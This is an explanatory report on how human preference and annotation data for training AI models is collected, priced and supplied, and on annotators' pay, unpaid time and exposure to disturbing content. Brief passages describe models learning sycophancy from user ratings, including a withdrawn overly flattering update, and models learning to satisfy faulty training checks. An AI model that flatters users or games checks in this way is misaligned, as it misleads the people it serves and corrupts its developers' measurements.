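# Regulation and ethical guidelines for collecting human feedback data to train AI

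## What is human feedback data, and who produces it?

Human feedback data consists of human judgements and example answers that AI developers use to train a model after its first training on raw text. People compare two answers to the same question, write the reply a good assistant would give, grade outputs against a list of criteria, or flag harmful text. Those paid to do this are called annotators, and also labellers, raters or AI trainers. Most work through a vendor, a company that developers hire to find and manage them.

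Developers need human feedback data because the first stage of training only teaches a model to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at that stage. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated text about the rights of plant breeders. Later stages of training turn the model into an assistant. Example answers teach it the form of a conversation. Preference-based training then moves it towards answers that people like better, and is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it uses a separate scoring model. A newer stage rewards correct answers to tasks that a computer can check, such as sums or code. Human judgement is still needed for what no program can check, such as whether a story is good.

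### One comparison from start to finish

Developers rarely publish how they collect preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one of the fullest public accounts. It includes 40,476 preference comparisons and the annotation instructions, the written rules annotators use to judge.

They took their prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots, and removed material that was harmful, illegal or full of personal details. Two different models, from a set of seventeen, answered each prompt. In an example from the instructions, the prompt is "Who won the Euro 2024", meaning the European football championship. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. Response 2 gets the date and city right but wrongly names England as the winner.

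The annotator has to say which response is better, and the instructions leave less room for personal taste than the word "preference" suggests. They begin with a list of reasons to skip the task, including requests for medical or legal advice. If the task goes ahead, the annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and justifies each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. The annotator then compares the two responses on a six-step scale, from Response 1 being much better to Response 2 being much better, and explains the choice in another sentence or two. Helpfulness counts most, correctness next, and length matters only in a tie. The instructions specify that Response 1 is the better answer to the football question, despite its two errors, because the user asked who won.

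A preference comparison records which answer a person judged better under the buyer's rules. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be judged better than the alternative, so it may still be incorrect.

The rules and tools that annotators get affect how much their labels improve the trained model. In an experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the model's test score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had guidelines and notes on what each task called for, and 3.2 points when they could also consult search engines and strong language models. Wang and colleagues let their annotators use a search engine but not a chatbot.

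The next step is a quality check. Three to five people score each pair independently, and Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that are closest together. They discard the pair if those three differ by more than two points. For example, if four people give −3, −2, −2 and +1, where negative numbers favour Response 1, the +1 is dropped. The remaining scores average −2.33, which rounds to −2, so Response 1 is rated better. Agreement in the finished dataset is high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though this is partly due to the filter. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists another standard check, which is to mix in tasks with a known answer and see who gets them wrong.

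Filters of this kind can hide how unsteady preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample was tiny, the task was about how chatbots use what they remember of a user, and clear preferences were more consistent than slight ones. If people contradict themselves this often, it makes more sense to model the probability that A beats B, as developers do, than to train a model as if A always wins.

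### The Bradley–Terry formula

The probability comes from a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward score. The Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical tool for paired contests, turns two such scores into a prediction of which answer a person would choose:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

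Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives the Spain answer 2.0 and the England answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, e to the power −1.5 is about 0.22, and 1 / (1 + 0.22) is about 0.82. The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer the Spain answer 82% of the time. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

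Training compares the prediction with the annotators' choice and applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. The annotators chose Spain, so the penalty is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and the scores barely change. If they had chosen England, the penalty would have been 1.70, and training would have adjusted the two scores about four and a half times as strongly. Wang and colleagues used a variant that gives more weight to strong preferences, and they left out ties.

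The reward model then takes the annotators' place. For every prompt, the model being trained writes four answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the other three and less likely if below, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B this way. Its score on Arena Hard, where another AI model judges answers to 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

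The 87.0 came from a reward model trained on the English-language comparisons. With one trained on the multilingual comparisons, the same procedure reached only 69.8. But the English reward model had learned to favour longer answers, even though the instructions told annotators to lean towards the shorter answer in a tie. It ranked a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but above a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For the multilingual reward model, the drop was only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

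The two groups of annotators also worked for different vendors, and one group gave firmer judgments than the other. Wang and colleagues suspect the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Either way, the conditions under which people judge can affect the data, which is one reason rules about the work may matter for the model.

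### Other kinds of feedback

Comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. For written demonstrations, annotators write the ideal reply themselves, and the model learns to imitate it. Early assistants depended heavily on these demonstrations. According to Lambert, models now write most ordinary answers better than people do, and developers have shifted their spending on human work other than comparisons towards new prompts and problems at the edge of what models can solve.

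Much of the newer work consists of writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging the answer to one particular prompt. In an example that Lambert reprints, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and also includes softer criteria such as engaging language. A model can then grade thousands of attempts against the list, so the expert's judgement works a little like an automatic test. Models can write rubrics too, but developers pay professionals for them in fields where good work is hard to define. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news portal, describes how a copywriter who had lost her work to ChatGPT joined several hundred people on a project for the vendor Mercor. They invented user requests, wrote ideal answers and explained in detail what made those answers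 ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees make up much of this better-qualified workforce.

Safety annotators read harmful requests and the answers to them so that a model can learn to refuse or handle such requests. Wang and colleagues filtered out harmful material beforehand and told their annotators to skip any that remained, but other projects consist almost entirely of it. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* quotes an open letter of May 2024 in which 97 data labellers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi described being exposed to material that included murder, child abuse and rape, often for more than eight hours a day. The letter lists labelling for ChatGPT as one source of this exposure,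 but it covers several kinds of work and does not show how much of the exposure came from training chatbots.

Ordinary users also give feedback when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies in a chat window. It is often unclear how companies use this feedback. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT offers two answers, and they can only presume that the choice will train a later reward model. Lambert notes that some companies may use such choices solely to evaluate their models. These users are unpaid, so they are not annotators, and labour law does not clearly apply to what they do.

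AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale example, a language model chooses between two answers based on principles written by people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while model judgements are consistent but repeat the same bias. He expects large training operations to keep needing both kinds of data.

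### The supply chain

NVIDIA hired more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions for its project through two vendors. Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for general, scientific and coding tasks, and Translated did the same for tasks in other languages. Over half of the annotators for general tasks were in the United States. About a quarter of the annotators for coding tasks were in the United States, a fifth were in India and 15% were in Egypt.

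Work usually passes from the developer, who writes or approves the instructions and pays for the result, to a vendor and then to the annotator, often with another company in between. Privacy International cites a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that many Kenyan annotators working for Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI, and some did not know what they were training. Their projects had names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". At Mercor, the copywriter's managers spoke only of "the client". Dias (2026), in *Data Work is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, finds that across the wider trade in training data, the person doing a task often cannot learn who is buying.

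Preference comparisons work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so developers cannot simply collect them years ahead. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with the early ones used largely to sort out the instructions. Because demand comes in bursts, vendors have to be able to recruit workers quickly and then let them go.

The two main kinds of data work vendor are online platforms and outsourcing firms, a distinction drawn in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024). A platform distributes tasks over the internet to independent contractors, who work from wherever they live. An outsourcing firm, known in the trade as a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, has employees, managers and an office. Platforms are cheap and quick to scale. Outsourcing firms charge more, but they can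 train a stable team, send poor work back for correction and keep confidential material on their own premises.

For the annotator the difference is largely legal. Employees of an outsourcing firm have at least some protection under labour law. Contractors on a platform lack the protections of an employment contract, and a dispute may first have to settle whether the platform is their employer. Lawyers call it misclassification when a contract treats someone as a contractor but the facts of the work make them an employee. Many annotators are contractors. Technology companies typically outsource the work to poorer countries, where companies, call centres and startups recruit some annotators, but according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) most use global platforms, where they operate as independent "work providers".

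In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) studied the trade in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, with comparisons elsewhere, and found many arrangements between the open marketplace and the conventional firm. Platforms that began as open marketplaces now train and supervise teams for particular clients, much as firms do. Some developers run their own platforms, such as Microsoft's UHRS, where outside companies supply the workers. Tubaro and colleagues also doubt that legal status matters as much as people hope. In both models, the developer sets the standards and priorities and makes suppliers compete, so the researchers expect poor pay and conditions in both and consider reclassifying contractors as employees too narrow a remedy by itself.

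### What rules can govern: the work, the data and the market

Rules about the work protect annotators. They cover contracts, pay, exposure to disturbing material and algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign tasks, monitor workers and close their accounts. Rules about the data cover the accuracy of labels, the content of instructions and the personal details that end up in prompts or annotators' files. Rules about the market would cover who may buy, what vendors must disclose and what contracts may forbid.

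These three concerns can easily arise separately. A chatbot user who clicks a thumbs-up may have rights over the data but none as a worker, and an outsourcing firm can treat its staff well and still sell carelessly made labels. Existing law also covers the three unevenly. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, finds some measures on data protection and platform work in the United States, China, the European Union and India, while action on algorithmic management in the Global South is only beginning.

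Mercor, whose past customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The market for this data therefore raises the question of whether a vendor should be free to serve rival developers in rival countries. A minimum wage for annotators would not answer that question, and privacy law would be relevant only where the data contains personal details.

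## How much human feedback does AI training need, and what does it cost?

Developers of the leading models do not publish how many preference comparisons they buy. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and explained how they collected it. Any estimate of how much feedback training needs has to start from a few public datasets and from what vendors earn.

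### How the datasets have grown

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, people were the only workable source of good example answers and reliable comparisons. Some early public datasets came from crowd workers or volunteers who judged simple prompts with few quality checks, and Wang and colleagues consider that data poor by 2025 standards. In 2023, Meta collected the human data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

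NVIDIA's October 2024 dataset has 9,125 comparisons, and its March 2025 successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476. Three to five annotators judged each pair in the newer set, so it took at least 121,000 judgements. Just under half of the newer set covers general requests. Another 22% is code in 14 programming languages, 20% is conversation in 13 languages other than English (almost a third of it in Chinese), and 12% is science and mathematics. Each judgement also takes more work, because the average conversation an annotator reads before comparing the answers grew from 711 to 2,638 characters.

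Machine-made data has grown much faster. Alpaca, a set of example answers from 2023, had 52,000 prompts. By Lambert's count, newer sets such as Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 have more than a million, and OpenThoughts 3 has about a thousand times as much text as Alpaca. Language models wrote most of the text in these sets.

### How a small human-checked set steers millions of labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how a developer can build a large dataset with a small amount of human judgement. The Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million, and people checked only a small part of them.

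The first stage began with annotators checking a set of comparisons under strict rules. They had to look up factual claims in a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Skywork calls the results gold labels. It then trained a reward model on other comparisons, which language models had labelled, and tested it against the gold ones. Wherever the reward model did badly, Skywork fetched similar comparisons from a large unchecked pool. If the reward model chose the wrong answer for a gold comparison, the procedure fetched eight similar ones. If it chose correctly, the number depended on p, the probability that it had given to the right answer:

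$$k = \lceil 8\,(1 - p) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model gave the Spain answer in the football example a probability of 0.82, the method would fetch two similar comparisons, since 8 × 0.18 is 1.44. At 0.55, it would fetch four. A group of language models then labelled the new comparisons by vote, with similar gold comparisons in the prompt as examples. A single human label could therefore help to find a weakness in the reward model and later to correct it.

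Eight rounds of this produced about a million comparisons. The second stage processed tens of millions more without human annotation. Skywork kept an existing label if its best reward model already gave it high confidence. It also used a second reward model, trained only on the human-checked data, to help decide what to keep.

The method worked well. One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven tests. The best earlier open model in Skywork's comparison scored 73.8 and was almost nine times as large. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two tests that NVIDIA also used, the Skywork model scored 82.6 and 73.4. Wang and colleagues reached 82.4 and 73.7 with much larger reward models of the same conventional kind, trained on their 40,000 human comparisons. Their generative reward models, which write out a judgement in words, scored higher still. Skywork needed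 about 640 times as many comparisons to match the conventional models. The models differ too much for a clean test, but it looks as if a large quantity of machine labels can make up for their lower quality.

The human share was also larger than the second stage suggests. Skywork started with an earlier collection that combined datasets labelled by people and by models. For the first stage, it reserved every comparison in its sources that people had originally labelled, and somebody had already paid for that labelling.

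### What a judgement costs

Developers rarely disclose what they pay, so most current prices are estimates or offers. Lambert gives rough costs per comparison. For hourly rates, the best evidence is job adverts. AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board, collects these from vendors' public listings and summarises them in *The AI Training Rate Card* and *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. Two individual offers come from Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Chinese prices come from interviews with industry insiders in 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on data companies.

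| What the money buys | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One human preference comparison | $1 to over $10 | Estimate by Lambert |
| One AI judgement | Under $0.01 | Estimate by Lambert |
| An hour of AI training work of any kind | $50 (median); typically $35–150 | 3,262 advertised rates, AITraining.jobs, 5 December 2026 |
| An hour from a generalist with a degree | $50–60 | Advert by Mercor |
| An hour of science and mathematics work, or of trying to provoke harmful answers | $90 (median) | Adverts open to US residents, AITraining.jobs, 4 December 2026 |
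| An hour from a civil rights lawyer | $400 | Advert reported by PYMNTS |
| A record of a user's actions in an app | 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–440) | Insiders quoted by 硅星人 |
| A full record of a complex work task | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | Insiders quoted by 硅星人 |

People may earn less than the rates vendors advertise, and those rates vary widely for similar work. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one.

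An hourly rate is also hard to convert into a price per comparison. At $1 to $10 each, NVIDIA's 40,476 comparisons would cost between $40,000 and $400,000. But if three annotators each spend 20 minutes on a pair, which seems reasonable for long answers and written justifications, each comparison takes an hour of work, or $50 at the advertised median. Mercor, a vendor, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that ratio, the buyer would pay $75 per comparison and about $3 million for the dataset. This estimate is probably too high, because many of NVIDIA's annotators lived in countries where pay is lower. Still, $1 would not buy three careful judgements from specialists. An AI judge could label the whole set for about $400 at most.

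Buyers also pay for data they never use. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller six-week contract at around $500,000 and expects much of the data in the early batches to be discarded. An inexperienced team may see no improvement from the rest either. He thinks developers have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

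### From cheap labels to specialists

Cheap bulk labelling still exists, and some of it is nearly worthless. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the hidden side of China's data trade, describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through many layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan (22 to 44 US cents). The first 5% of the data was done carefully, and the rest was padding. Developers now test for this by training a model with and without a supplier's data, and they permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help.

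Developers shifted to specialists partly because of bad data. According to 凤凰网, the industry had also begun to fear that progress would stall, because chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable enough for real work. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics that can serve as similar tests in fields such as finance and advertising.

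Recruitment has shifted toward people with relevant expertise. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science tasks, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Handshake AI, a competitor, employs about 800 experts full time, according to Huxiu.

Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He sells that knowledge, so his claim alone is weak evidence, but his company's accounts are consistent with it. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. These companies still pay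 people even though they have the best AI judges in the world. The $2 billion in annual revenue that Mercor claims, as reported by Lazarus (2026) in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, is June's revenue multiplied by twelve.

The advertised rates look plausible given these accounts. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, or about $520 per person per week for 30,000 people over 26 weeks. That is about ten hours a week at $50 an hour, and Mercor advertises for generalists to work 10 to 20. The accounts do not show how much of the work consists of preference comparisons, because Mercor also sells tests of finished models and other training material.

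Figures for whole countries are even less reliable. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Huxiu puts the core Chinese budget for advanced data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million, which is consistent with the Forbes estimate only if the two figures measure different things.

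### AI feedback

AI feedback is at least a hundred times cheaper than human comparisons. The gap is likely to widen, because models are getting better and cheaper while the cost of human labour stays about the same each year. Lambert advises new teams to try AI feedback first.

It is less clear whether AI feedback trains a model as well as human feedback does. Academic studies mostly find that the two work about equally well, yet the leading developers guard their human data as a competitive advantage. They may be paying for human data out of habit, but many of the early studies tested only chat, where a fluent AI judge does well. Later work on broader tests got the best results by sending the hard cases to people. *Hybrid Preferences*, from the American research institute Ai2, describes such a system, which decides whether a person or a model should judge each comparison.

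An AI judge's faults also carry over into the data it labels. Language models tend to rate their own answers, and those of models trained to write like them, above others. The first large datasets of this kind, from 2023, used GPT-4 as the judge, and it picked the right answer only 86% of the time on a standard test. Today's judges are much better, but developers still need comparisons that the judge did not label to find its errors. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 labelled, as Wang and colleagues point out.

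People also supply the standard that the judge applies, such as the principles in Constitutional AI. In one published method, a model writes the rubric for a science question from an ideal answer, so the method also needs a source of ideal answers.

### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and code, a developer can often do without a judge, because a program can compare the model's result with the known answer or run the code against a set of tests. Developers can also use these checks to produce preference comparisons automatically, by pairing a correct solution with a wrong one. They can automate comparisons for some writing too. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem twice, once with the rule about the letter and once without it, and records the poem written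 with the rule as the preferred one, without anyone having to read either.

People still provide the problems and the checks, and they can get both wrong. Developers used SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, to measure their models. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using it and that a review of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). In training, a faulty check is worse than a faulty label because training applies it repeatedly and the model learns to satisfy it.

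The newest version of this idea is the reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace such as a copy of an office program. A model attempts whole tasks in it, and software scores the results. Some researchers expect environments to partly replace human feedback. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds these environments, in July 2026. Vendors that once sold labels now sell tasks, simulated software and scoring rules, and they hire experts to design them.

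### Ratings from users

Chatbot users give feedback for free and in quantities that no vendor could match, and some companies train on it. Midjourney, for example, shows several images for each request and uses the customer's choice to train later models. Companies can also infer satisfaction from behaviour, such as whether someone closes the tab or repeats a question.

A problem with user feedback is that users judge answers to their own questions. Lambert says the field has not settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also compare the answers, since people tend to favour replies that agree with them. A model trained on such choices learns sycophancy, which means flattering users and endorsing their beliefs at the expense of the truth. A developer can give paid annotators prompts written by someone else, but cannot separate the two roles for ordinary users.

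User ratings can reward flattery, because a thumbs-up records only that an answer pleased the person who asked. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update that was overly flattering. Users can tell a developer a great deal about tone and convenience, but they are much less help with medical advice, where they usually cannot tell whether the answer is right. A developer that relies on their ratings needs someone else to check answers for flattery and errors.

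### Where people are hard to replace

Developers mostly no longer need people to write ordinary example answers, and their need for people to compare everyday chat answers in bulk is shrinking. Demand is large and still growing for experts who can set difficult tasks and write criteria for judging them. Developers also need a set of human-checked comparisons to keep AI judges accurate. This set can be small, perhaps tens of thousands of items, but it has to be high quality and renewed as the developers' models change.

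How long developers will need human feedback depends on what they use it for. Some annotators check things that don't depend on opinion, such as whether a proof is valid or a date is correct. Better models can take over that work, and are doing so quickly. In other cases, the developer wants to know what people themselves think, for example whether Korean speakers find a reply polite, or which of two honest answers a worried patient would rather read. Models can predict those judgements, often very well, but developers can only check the predictions by asking people. Lambert is therefore probably right that developers will keep needing human data for these questions.

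That does not guarantee that annotators will earn more. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. 茄子 reports that the company expects it to reach 56% by 2030. If it does, less than half of what customers pay would go to contractors, compared with at most two-thirds now.

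## What is known about annotators' pay and working conditions?

Only the vendors know who all their annotators are, so outside researchers cannot draw a random sample. Researchers look for annotators through unions, workers' groups and social media, and most of what is known about pay and conditions comes from those who chose to answer.

### Who the researchers asked

The main study of annotators in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. AWU-CWA is a union for people who work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its contractors. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some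 rated chatbot answers, while others rated search results or moderated content, so the figures describe a wider group than the people who produce human feedback data.

The survey probably overstates how common the problems are, because people with a grievance have more reason to fill in a union's questionnaire. There may also be some bias the other way, because the survey misses people who gave up early, and others may have kept quiet because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Answers about a company's rules are more reliable than percentages. If several people at one vendor say that it doesn't pay for training, that is probably true for their colleagues in the same job. But the share of all respondents who train unpaid depends on which vendors' workers happened to see the survey. The study also puts the share of independent contractors at 19% in one place and 23% in another, and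 a few of its findings are based on about twenty answers.

GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) covers Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. For the report, the Aapti Institute reviewed existing research, interviewed 38 experts and held three regional consultations. Organisers and former content moderators took part, but there was no survey of workers, so the report describes problems but not how common they are. It also covers annotation together with content moderation, the work of checking social media posts for harmful material. Many of its most specific claims about targets and penalties come from Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), an investigation based on interviews with 113 workers, so where the two reports agree, they often rely on the same evidence.

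### Low and unpredictable pay

Workers in the American survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity convert to $22,620 a year. Part-time employees, the largest group, had a median of $14.60 an hour, and full-time employees had a median of $21. Independent contractors reported $20.50, but only 21 of them gave a figure. US law does not guarantee independent contractors a minimum wage or overtime pay.

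More than half of the respondents had a second job, and a quarter relied on public assistance such as food aid. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Low pay is one likely reason for this hardship. However, a third of respondents had a disability and many worked part-time, so some of the hardship may have started before the job.

Annotators' pay in Kenya first drew wide attention in 2023, when Time magazine reported that the outsourcing firm Sama had paid workers there as little as $1.32 an hour after tax, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The workers reviewed tens of thousands of passages of text about murder, rape and child sexual abuse to train ChatGPT to filter out such language. American contractors working on ChatGPT earned around $15 an hour at the time, according to GIZ.

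Kenyan pay does not seem to have risen much since. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 Kenyan data workers. Most labelled data, half also moderated content, and 33 checked user preferences, for example in chatbots. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month before tax, and all but one earned $500 or less, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earns $250 a month for a 50-hour week makes about $1.15 an hour.

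This sample has the same weakness as the American one, since the respondents belonged to a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. Some may also have misread the questions. Fifty-one said they had worked directly for OpenAI, which is hard to believe because OpenAI's best-known Kenyan project went through Sama. But such misunderstandings would not explain why so few people reported more than $400 a month.

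Platforms often pay by the task. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Pay at outsourcing firms can also be unpredictable. According to GIZ, bonuses make up 50% to 70% of some workers' pay, and workers who miss their targets lose them. In the Philippines, some firms punish a whole team when one member falls short, for instance by cancelling days off.

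Vendors say they pay at least the legal minimum. When Silva (2026) put the evidence on pay to several companies for *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Appen said that under its new rates every contributor earns at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said it had safeguards to the same effect. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, is more sceptical. It interviews managers as well as workers, so it relies less on people who volunteer because they have complaints. Fairwork had rated four of the 30 vendors that Silva found supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. All four scored below 5 out of 10, and only two guaranteed the minimum wage. Scale AI calls Fairwork's ratings too subjective.

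Both sides could be right about the minimum wage if they count hours differently. A vendor can pay more than the minimum for every hour spent on tasks, while the annotator averages less than the minimum over the week once time spent waiting and training is included.

### Unpaid time

Two-thirds of the respondents in the American survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. More than half had taken unpaid tests to qualify for work they might not get.

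Unpaid hours lower a worker's real hourly rate. A person who earns $15 an hour for 29 paid hours makes $435 a week. With three unpaid hours, the real rate is 435 / 32, or $13.59. With eight unpaid hours, it is $11.76. Missouri, where one of the interviewed raters lives, had a minimum wage of $13.75 in 2025, so three hours of unpaid waiting would put this person below the minimum there. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked people whether they had ever done this calculation. Of the 22 who had, 16 believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid are the most likely to check, so this result is weak evidence about everyone else.

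Working conditions depend heavily on the type of contract. Training was unpaid for 56% of independent contractors and 10% of full-time employees. The exact figures are uncertain because about thirty contractors answered, but where a union chose to post the survey is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

*The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, published by AlgorithmWatch in August 2025, found the same pattern among people who train chatbots. Its reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50, mainly from Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier and its competitors. A British student spent 36 hours on paid tasks at $15 an hour and 12 hours on unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour, below the national minimum wage. Other Outlier workers estimated their real earnings at about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States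 and $7 in Germany. These estimates are guesses from memory, and reporters looking for exploitation tend to find people who have experienced it. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who spent 34% of their working hours on unpaid work (7.8 of 22.7 hours a week).

Outlier's own adverts confirm part of this. In some of them, Outlier warned British applicants that it might pay lower rates while they learned a project or if they ran over the time limit. Some adverts offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour even for the main work. The adverts are better evidence of the practice than interviews, which depend on who chose to talk to a reporter.

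Time limits are another source of unpaid work. On some projects, annotators are paid nothing for a task if the timer runs out before they finish. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a project that gave people two hours to provoke a model into a bad answer. Anyone who failed was not paid for the two hours, so testers would earn less when the model was harder to provoke.

### Psychological harm from safety annotation

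Many annotators see disturbing material. Of the 134 Kenyans, 60 saw graphic content every day and another 25 every other day, while 45 never did. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that those who saw more of it earned more, even among people with similar hours and experience. In the American survey, 70% had received a consent form for sensitive content. Most could refuse or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A rater at Telus said refusing could mean having no tasks at all.

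The amount of harm is much less certain. According to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, Equidem recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, such as anxiety and depression, among 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. One person can report several incidents, so the number of workers harmed may be lower than 60. The full group of 113 interviewees also included many moderators. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of the investigation, puts 42 of them at firms that worked for Meta.

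Research on content moderators has found high levels of stress and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder. Safety annotators may face a similar risk, but rates of illness measured among video moderators do not necessarily apply to people who write and grade harmful prompts, because the work can be quite different. A moderator may watch videos of killings all day, while someone who tests a chatbot mostly reads and writes text. Some annotation is closer to moderation, however. A Kenyan annotator told AFP about spending whole days outlining the wounds of dead people in photographs, so that a model could learn to write autopsy reports.

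Companies dispute some of the accounts. In replies to Equidem summarised by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, and Meta said it requires its contractors to have trained staff on site at all hours to support reviewers. Dawn quotes Scale AI as saying that it warns workers about sensitive topics beforehand, lets them stop at any time and offers mental health resources.

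Some 62% of American respondents said that their employer provided no mental health support, 22% had access to therapy online or by phone, and 1% had a limit on the time they spent on sensitive content. Workers may also not use the support they are offered. Experts told GIZ that in Indonesia a wellness break counts against a worker's productivity figures, or the worker has to make up the time in unpaid overtime. Some people avoid counselling because they fear losing their jobs, and non-disclosure agreements make them reluctant to tell even a therapist what they have seen. A rule that only required vendors to offer counselling might therefore change little.

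### Sudden loss of work

In the American survey, 31% of respondents had their accounts suspended at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over a supposed breach of the platform's guidelines. Support sent what looked like an automated reply, and the worker regained access only because a manager who knew them stepped in. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended him for a policy breach while he was waiting for $20 to $30 in wages, which he never received.

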